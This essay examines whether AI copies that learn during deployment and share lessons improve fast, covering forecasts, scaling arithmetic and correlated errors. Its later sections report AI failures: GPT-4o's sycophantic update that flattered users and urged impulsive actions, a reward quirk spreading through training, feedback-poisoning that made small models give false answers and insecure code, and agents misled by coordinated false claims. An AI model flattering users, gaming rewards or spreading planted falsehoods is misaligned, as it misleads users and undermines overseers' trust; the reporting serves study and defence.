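A model could learn every job by storing the lessons from each one separately. That alone would make it more versatile than any person, and if enough copies worked as accountants, it might also become the best accountant. But it would start each new kind of work as a beginner unless lessons from its earlier work carried over.

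Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is discouraging for pooled learning. AI companies also pay for separate training exercises in using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel sees this as indirect evidence of the problem, since the exercises would be pointless if models could pick up such skills on the job. He also thinks people underrate how much of any job is specific to one company. In small experiments with shared stores, lessons from other kinds of task helped a lot in a simulated household but much less on websites.

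A year later, Patel was more optimistic in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), pointing out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Similarly, they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many fields. But these are discoveries about how to build and train models. A better training method can improve every skill at once, unlike a lesson about one supplier's ordering system. Patel's examples are therefore better evidence for rapid progress through research than through pooled experience.

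### Returns from a growing fleet

Patel doubts the last claim himself. In December 2025 he expected the first thousand copies working as consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he questioned whether the millionth would learn anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He also expected human-level learning on the job to arrive gradually, over another five to ten years. That June, he had thought a model that could learn on the job might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly".

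### What a lead would be worth

Even gradual gains could change how AI companies compete. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argued that the returns to being ahead will grow once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model attracts the most complicated and useful work. Models from different companies would also become less alike, because their copies would learn from different work.

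If models learned mainly from deployment, companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. In that case, Anthropic would have lost four months of experience, and a rival with a worse model could have used the time to catch up. Earlier release would also leave less time for safety tests.

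Patel had been less worried about a runaway leader in December 2025. He expected rivals to work out how any new learning feature was built and soon copy it. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition, and the three biggest AI companies were still overtaking one another every month or so.

Both predictions could come true, because a rival can copy a method much more easily than it can obtain the leader's sessions. How much the extra sessions help depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the leader has 60% of all use and its rival has 40%, the leader has 1.5 times as many sessions. It then improves 50% faster if progress is proportional to the number of sessions, but only about 4% faster if progress grows with the tenth root of that number, since $1.5^{0.1} \approx 1.04$. One good idea from the rival's researchers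 could easily outweigh a 4% advantage.

### Why Patel changed his mind

For much of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

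A year earlier, some people had argued that companies could first build millions of automated AI researchers and leave them to discover how to make models that learn from experience. Patel found this "super implausible" and compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. He doubted that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

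Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade him. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In the autumn of 2026, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It did this even though there is very little evidence, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

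Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can run an experiment to find out. Trying thousands of ideas from neighbouring fields could bring large gains. Douglas, for example, argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did, and by 2017 many of them had already seen that attention, its central component, was useful.

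Patel also relies on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. The OpenAI figure measures usage, which is weaker evidence than a measure of what researchers achieve with the agents.

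In his new forecast, Patel expects AI that is very good at one job, AI research, to produce models as broadly capable as people. The forecast doesn't depend on pooling lessons from accountants and video editors, and Patel still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the discovery of how to do it.

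### Faster progress without pooled lessons

The best public measurement of AI's effect on AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up, and they tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

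The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

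Capability can therefore rise quickly even if copies don't pool what they learn while working for customers. Pooling may still contribute, because Anthropic also uses many copies for its own research and can train on those sessions without any customer's permission. METR's public figures don't separate the stages of training, so they can't show whether such sessions contributed.

Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that models could transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would redesign work around what the models did well. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than half.

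Others expect faster research to have narrower effects. Lambert (2026) predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to produce models that are dramatically different in nature. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

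### Contact with the real world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre full of automated researchers would mostly get better at passing its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. If graders are that unreliable for code, they are probably worse at judging how well a company is run.

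Reed begins by observing that models become good at what they can practise. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work in the form of the code itself. For most other jobs, there are only descriptions and advice, which don't show the work being done. A model that learned more from each example still wouldn't improve at these jobs, because it would have no examples to learn from. Reed thinks models face the same problem in most occupations that they would face in programming if the internet had never existed.

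Reed thinks simulation can't replace real experience when success depends on what other people want. Customers reveal their preferences by choosing, so the information doesn't exist until someone offers them something. He also doesn't expect researchers to perfect a general learning algorithm in isolation and then release it to learn everything else, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which algorithm was best.

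Patel answers a similar objection by saying that good general tests do exist. Researchers could measure how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also reports a study he funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han found that better data explains more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs do. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

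Reed also believes that better data has mattered more than better algorithms, so the two disagree mainly about whether a laboratory can produce the data it still needs. Han's study supports Patel's view where the relevant text already exists, but it can't show what happens in work that nobody has recorded. Even an unfamiliar video game doesn't include customers who may change their minds.

If Reed is right, companies with detailed records of their own work have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies may run businesses themselves to get the experience. Pooled learning would also matter more, because combining the lessons of many working copies would be the quickest way to improve a model that can't practise in-house. Reed counts Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" as an early version of his own view. But some lessons take a fixed amount of time no matter how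 many copies are working. A million copies can gather a million days of experience in one day, but they can't find out in December whether the wholesaler's customers will still be buying in June after a price rise.

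## How much does each further copy add?

Patel questioned what a millionth consultant copy could add. He guessed that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies, with each tenfold increase removing the same percentage of the remaining errors. The usual reply is that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases, and that even a billionth copy doing research could find something new. Both views can be right about the same fleet, because a few copies are enough to learn the common cases but not the rare ones.

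### Common lessons and rare ones

Suppose a developer wants to know how long customers take, on average, to answer a reminder about an unpaid bill. Every copy that sends reminders can record an answer. But the copies run the same weights, so they write similar reminders, and they all work in the same economy. Their observations are therefore correlated. If each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ observations are worth only

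$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand observations are worth about 91 independent ones and a million are worth about 100. No fleet can get past 100, which is $1/\rho$. Going from a thousand copies to a million shrinks the margin of error by less than 5%.

Suppose an odd combination of tax rules makes an invoicing program charge a customer twice, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance, $p$, of running into it. If the copies' encounters are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ copies sees the problem is $1-(1-p)^N$.

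| Copies | Value for a common average, in independent observations | Chance that any copy sees the rare problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 63% |

Seeing something once may not be enough to learn from it. Under a rule like MemCo's, which accepts a lesson only after a second success, a million copies would have a 26% chance of collecting the two successes required.

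A lesson about a one-in-a-million problem also helps only about one copy in a million, so it matters little unless the mistake is very serious. Rare problems matter more when there are many of them. If 100,000 different problems each affect one task in a million, 10% of all tasks involve one. After a thousand tasks, the fleet has encountered almost none of these problems. After a million, 3.7% of tasks still involve a problem that no copy has encountered, and after three million, 0.5% do.

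### What a power law would mean

Real work has problems of every degree of rarity, which is one way to get the power law that Patel guessed at:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

In the equation $E = AN^{-\alpha}$, $E$ is the error rate, $N$ is the number of copies, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how fast errors fall as $N$ grows. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as many copies would multiply the error rate by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, a cut of about 21%. Halving the error rate would take about a thousand times as many copies. The millionth copy would reduce the error rate by about 1/2,000 as much as the thousandth did.

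Such an exponent could arise if a job's problems fall into tiers, with the problems in each tier ten times rarer than those in the tier before. If each tier accounts for 21% less of the work than the one before, and a fleet ten times as large masters one more tier, then the remaining errors fall by 21% with each tenfold increase in copies, so $\alpha$ is 0.1. If each tier accounted for half as much work as the one before, $\alpha$ would be 0.3, and ten times the copies would halve the error rate. A long tail of rare problems therefore leaves more for later copies to find, but it also makes errors fall more slowly.

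The value 0.1 is only an illustration. No published study has established an exponent for a fleet of deployed AI copies. A thousandfold increase in copies would cut errors by half if $\alpha$ were 0.1, but by 97% if it were 0.5.

### Measurements on robots and small models

The 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* comes closest to measuring how much each further copy adds. The researchers trained the phone-packing policy with six fleet sizes. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so larger fleets also produced more data.

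| Robots | Success | Failure | Points gained per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 49.2% | – |
| 8 | 70.8% | 29.2% | 5.0 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 2.0 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.4 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.1 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1 |

The last column shows steeply diminishing returns, but the failure column shows much larger gains. With 24 times as many robots, the policy failed about 29 times less often, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1. Failures are the more useful measure for a company that has to pay for every botched box. The curve is rough, though, because the last step compares six failures with two in 120 attempts, a difference that could be chance. Packing one kind of box also has a much shorter tail of rare cases than consulting. On the stool-assembly task, doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 robots raised success by less than a percentage point.

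Adding robots also helped less when people had to correct them. In the earlier training stage, success at plugging in a phone charger was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. The researchers suggest that people could monitor and correct only a limited number of robots at once.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured what happens when one language model learns from several users at once. It used ARC puzzles, in which the solver uses examples to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each simulated user supplied 25 kinds of puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B trained on all its users' puzzles by imitating a stronger model's moves, then attempted 100 puzzles of kinds it had never seen. The penalty was one point for each wrong answer or extra example, and sixteen for a failed puzzle.

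Compared with the untrained model, training with one user cut the cost of the new puzzles by 29%, with two users by 40%, and with four by 39%. The lack of improvement beyond two users may reflect the limits of a small model or its teacher. The puzzles also share a set of basic operations, so 50 kinds may already have covered most of what there was to learn. Lenton and colleagues tested written notes with only one user and found no measurable benefit on unfamiliar puzzles.

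The variety of work the copies do may matter more than the number of copies. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) fitted formulas to results from training agents in simulated apps, then used them to predict the results of the largest training runs. A formula based only on the number of training examples was off by 0.171 on average, compared with 0.029 for one that included their variety. More apps and more complex user data raised the highest performance that training could reach, while more tasks in the same app affected how fast performance improved. If the same holds for real work, the first copy deployed in a hospital pharmacy would add more than the ten-thousandth copy deployed in an accounts department.

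### What search engines and payment apps have found

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, study companies that learn from customers' data. They distinguish across-user learning, which pools data from different customers, from within-user learning, which comes from the same customer's repeated use. Adding copies at new companies increases across-user learning, and keeping a copy at one company for longer increases within-user learning. In their model, a firm's advantage depends partly on the shape of its learning curve. Their article for managers, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, warns that people usually overestimate the advantage data gives.

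Search engines provide good evidence for the long tail. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, found that rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data and explained the overall differences in quality between search engines. In an experiment with a small search engine, they varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and found that more data about rare queries improved the results.

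Better results don't necessarily win many customers. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how market shares would change if Google shared its query and click data with Microsoft, and concluded that the effect may be limited. They estimated that correcting people's beliefs about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and making it easier to choose would raise its share by 15 percentage points. The two studies are compatible because one measured the quality of a small engine's results and the other estimated the market share of a much larger engine.

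Evidence from shopping and payments seems more contradictory. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, trained models on records from the Chinese payment app Alipay to predict things such as users' preferences. Accuracy rose until the data covered about 30 million users, then nearly levelled off. It also levelled off beyond about 60 days of history, because people keep buying the same things. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) found no clear plateau across ten combinations of software and algorithm on 11 public datasets. Recommendations usually kept improving as the data grew from 100,000 interactions to 100 million.

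The difference in scale could explain much of this. Alipay's users have a median of about six recorded events a day, so 30 million users over the 180 days in the test produce roughly 32 billion events. That is more than 300 times the largest sample in the recommender study, so that study may have stopped well before the plateau.

The plateau can also shift with how the records are stored. When Dou and colleagues compressed each user's repetitive history into a short series of codes, the model kept benefiting from more users and longer histories after the gains from raw records had faded. The raw records already contained some of the useful information, but repetition obscured it, much as near-duplicates crowded out better advice in ShareMem's unedited stores.

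### When results take months

More copies can save time when results arrive quickly. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), eight robots learning together to pick up a bowl and put it down reached 80% success in about 25 minutes, while two robots needed about two hours. But a single robot learned faster than two, because its surroundings never changed and it had less to adapt to.

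*AIRA_2* (2026) found a similar trade between workers and hours for AI agents in machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip and could build on solutions that the others had found. Eight agents working for three hours reached an average percentile of 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours, which used the same total chip time, reached 56.8. Scores for between one and eight agents closely fitted this formula, where $N$ is the number of agents and $t$ is the time in hours:

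$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N+1)$$

Diminishing returns are built into the formula, but they also appear in the raw scores. After 72 hours, one agent had reached 63.5, four had reached 76.5 and eight had reached 76.0. Eight agents that couldn't see one another's solutions reached 65.2, barely better than one agent.

Less is known about larger teams. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But it never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents helped.

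All these tasks give feedback within hours, but some patterns in retail sales take a year to repeat. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts. Theory suggested that forecast errors would shrink with both the number of products, $N$, and the length of their sales histories, $T$, at the rate $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{T}$. In practice, longer histories improved the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference. A month of sales data from earlier in the year doesn't show how products sell at Christmas, even if it covers a million of them. Newer models may be better at applying lessons from one product to another, but they still need data from at least one December.

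The same limit applies to copies that have to wait for the results of their decisions. If a project needs $k$ rounds of testing, each with $W$ hours of work that $N$ copies can divide among themselves, followed by a wait of $D$ hours for the outcome, the total time is

$$T_{\text{total}} = k\left(\frac{W}{N} + D\right)$$

Suppose the wholesaler wants to find the discount that keeps the most customers. Each round takes 1,000 hours of work, then six months to see who leaves, and the results determine which discount to try next. Four rounds would take one copy about two and a half years. A hundred copies would take two years and 40 hours, and a million copies would finish less than 40 hours sooner than that.

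Copies could reduce the number of rounds by trying many discounts at once, if the wholesaler has enough customers to divide among them. But all those trials would take place in the same six months, so the observations would again be correlated. If a recession began in that period, it would affect every group of customers, and even a million trials couldn't show how the discounts work in a good year.

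An early signal, such as complaints in the first week, could shorten later rounds, but the wholesaler would first have to wait six months to learn whether the customers who complain are the ones who leave.

A fleet that has been in service for years would constantly receive delayed results, but those results would concern decisions made by old checkpoints. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a result that took six months would arrive nearly 900 checkpoints after the decision. Fallah and colleagues' training became unstable with much more recent data.

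## How do mistakes spread when every copy learns from the same source?

Copies that learn from one source can all be wrong at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies each work out for themselves how a supplier wants prices entered, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. About 10 copies will make the mistake, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than 0.2%. If all 1,000 instead follow one entry in a shared store, and that entry has a 1% chance of being false, the average number of wrong copies is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong and a 99% chance that none are.

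Most real fleets fall somewhere between these cases. If $N$ copies each have a chance $p$ of being wrong, and the mistakes of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of wrong copies is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the standard deviation of the number of copies that make it is about 3 when the mistakes are independent and about 100 when they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.01 between any two copies' mistakes raises it from 3 to about 10.

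If every wrong price costs the wholesaler $50 to correct, sharing the entry doesn't change the average bill. Sharing matters a great deal, though, if its staff can correct only 20 orders a day, because they can handle 10 mistakes but not 1,000. However, a shared entry can draw on more evidence than any one copy has. If pooling that evidence cut the chance of error to 0.1%, the average number of wrong copies would fall from 10 to 1, though all 1,000 could still be wrong together.

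Copies that share the same mistakes are also poor at checking each other. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a price format wrong. If two copies work out the format independently, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times. If both rely on the same shared entry, which is equally likely to be wrong, they will both be wrong once in 100 times, and the second copy's approval adds no evidence that the format is right.

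### Would a different model make a better checker?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the stronger claim that errors become perfectly correlated when every institution uses the same model. That claim is too strong for copies of a language model, which can give different answers because they have different contexts.

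Models from different companies also share mistakes, so a checker from another company can miss some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of leaderboard questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their designs and makers differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting companies.

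Some of these shared errors may come from hard questions, which many models get wrong. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. Still, models from the same company had more similar errors than other pairs, so a checker from another company should catch some mistakes that a second copy would miss.

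### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and feedback, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

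A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information. But people tend to favour answers that agree with them. As with the polite thanks that misled Kongsilp's simulated judges, collecting more ratings doesn't average out this bias. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

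Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its written principles for the model discouraged it. Some expert testers, who talked to each new version to judge its behaviour, reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over their impressions and released the update.

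The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the fault because, like the new reward, they largely measured whether users liked the answers. Cursor's release tests had a similar weakness when its model learned to make broken tool calls.

OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return to this version daily.

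OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A rollback works only if the developer still has a good checkpoint to return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

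OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also trained its next main model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic by using a sycophancy score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. Early results from real traffic are better evidence, because the test may resemble the reward used in training. In those results, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI notes that changing a system prompt is easy but affects a model's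 answers less than further training does.

### A habit that reached the next models

A reward for one kind of conversation can change all the others. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including Nerdy, which was playful and fond of wordplay. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward for this personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same task that didn't.

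Responses using ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. All the copies shared the same weights, and nothing in the training limited the habit to the Nerdy setting, where it had been rewarded.

The habit then reached later models through their training data. OpenAI trains new models partly on answers that earlier ones wrote, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It had noticed the rise in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, but didn't trace the cause until after GPT-5.4. In March 2026 it withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the cause was found, so OpenAI had to add an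 instruction to its coding agent not to mention goblins.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count once somebody thinks to look. A tendency to recommend one supplier slightly too often could spread the same way and would be much harder to recognise.

### Can a few users change the model for everyone?

The people who rated GPT-4o's answers weren't trying to damage it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could deliberately use feedback to make a model give false answers to other people. They used two small open models with about seven billion weights each.

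In a multiple-choice test, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% of the time after it. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

A few bad ratings can affect a model even when a large company collects many more honest ones. In these experiments, the effect depended mainly on the number of bad ratings and much less on their share of the total. Even when honest ratings outnumbered bad ones by a hundred to one, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bad ratings all favour the same answer, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

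The effect was far weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most such tests about facts, it went back to what it had originally learned. Even in a preliminary test where half the ratings were bad, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. But when the altered model wrote code, 60% of its programs had a security flaw. In the multiple-choice test, a second training algorithm produced a much smaller effect than the first, at about 11%.

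The results show that small models are vulnerable, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial one. A company can filter ratings before training and limit how much any one account counts. Differential privacy would impose that limit automatically. Someone with many accounts could get around it, so the company would also have to detect accounts that act together.

### How a bias passes through saved records

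A record in a shared store can be accurate and still teach a bad habit. In GitHub's test, copies caught planted false entries because the code contradicted them, but nothing contradicts a correct answer that is too long. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a preference for long answers could pass from one agent to another through such records.

The first agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions. For each question, an evaluator that favoured longer answers picked one, which the software saved. A second agent, whose own evaluator had no such preference, looked up these saved answers before answering questions. Liu measured the distance between this agent's results and the results it gave when an unbiased evaluator had picked the saved answers. The distance is zero if the bias doesn't carry over.

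For an agent running DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). The store in this test kept the saved answers without losing information, so the bias came from the evaluator's choices, not from careless rewriting. When a language model merged and summarised the records, the distance fell to 2.03, probably because summaries shorten long answers. But summarising isn't always safe, since Zhang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting could ruin correct lessons.

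Liu also mixed biased and unbiased records and found no safe level of biased records. The distance rose steadily from 1.2 when 20% of the records were biased to 9.7 when all of them were.

The effect didn't appear with two other models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for authoritative phrases such as "studies show" also didn't pass to the second agent in any of 15 controlled runs. The study is small and looks at one harmless preference, and its comparison between models used only 12 training tasks and six test tasks. The distance also doesn't show how much a user would notice. The study's most practical lesson is that a team should check what its evaluator rewards before letting it choose what to save.

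### When a group agrees on something false

Copies that talk to one another can also come to share a false belief and then save it. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then joined a conversation in which other agents had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In some tests the model answered right after the conversation, and in others it saved a summary and answered later using only that summary.

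The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly alone and then got wrong in groups whose members had no special roles.

| Model | Answering in the conversation | Answering later from a saved summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.42 | 2.96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.45 | 11.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.27 | 34.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.26 | 49.40 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.69 | 85.13 |

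GPT-5 mostly recovered once the conversation was over, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all its new mistakes. Llama did even worse with the summary than in the conversation, perhaps because the summary included the false answer without the surrounding discussion.

Xu and colleagues also tested groups with assigned roles, such as an agent that invented details, one that posed as an expert, and one that doubted the claim and then gave in. With these groups, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 63.67% of the questions incorrectly in the conversation and 55.63% from memory. The figures for GPT-5 were 31.03% and 1.67%, but the second is inconsistent with other figures in the paper. GPT-5 got 17.63% of all the questions wrong when alone. If the group had changed only 1.67% of GPT-5's correct answers, its total error rate from memory would be at most about 19%, but the paper reports 39.33%.

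Adding more agents didn't always make a false claim more convincing. Groups with assigned roles influenced the model most when they had six members. When they had nine or more, the model made fewer mistakes than it had made alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such large, well-coordinated groups looked suspicious.

Defences such as telling the model to start from its own knowledge, or training it to resist false claims, reduced the effect by an average of 74.40%. But too much resistance also does harm, because a copy that distrusts every shared lesson would lose the benefit of sharing along with the risk. When the researchers trained Llama only on examples of resisting a group, it gave wrong answers to 38.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even though the other agents were now giving the right answer. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that to 1.1%.

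These groups were lying on purpose, and the questions came with a fixed set of answers, so the percentages don't predict how often honest copies would mislead each other. But the experiment does suggest that a shared store should count a copy as confirming a claim only if that copy tested it. Five copies may all repeat a claim because they read it in the same entry, and if the store treats them as five confirmations, one copy's guess can come to look well established.

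### When sharing makes a mistake easier to fix

People are more likely to notice a mistake that every copy makes. Suppose one in 200 affected users complains. If 1,000 copies have the same fault, the company can expect about five complaints that all describe the same thing. If ten copies have ten different faults, there is a 95% chance that nobody complains. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within two days largely because so many people had the same experience.

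One correction can then fix every copy. If each of $N$ copies makes $r$ decisions a day that depend on a lesson, the chance of error is $p$, and people take $T$ days to find and correct a mistake, the average number of wrong decisions is

$$N \times p \times r \times T$$

This holds for shared and separate mistakes alike, so sharing reduces the average harm whenever it shortens $T$. Suppose 1,000 copies each make ten such decisions a day, and each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are separate and go unnoticed for 200 days, ten copies are wrong on average, and together they make 20,000 wrong decisions. If the mistake is shared and people fix it in two days, the average is only 200. In the 1% of cases where all 1,000 copies are wrong, they make 20,000 wrong decisions in those two days, as many as the ten copies make in 200.

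Waymo runs the same software on its whole fleet of driverless taxis, so a flaw in it can affect every car. Some of the cars had driven into chains and gates across roads, and a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), put the number of vehicles potentially affected at 1,212. Waymo released a new version on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on the entire fleet by 26 December, whereas human drivers with the same habit would each have needed retraining. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), which was filed with the regulator, states that the new version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but it gives no rate.

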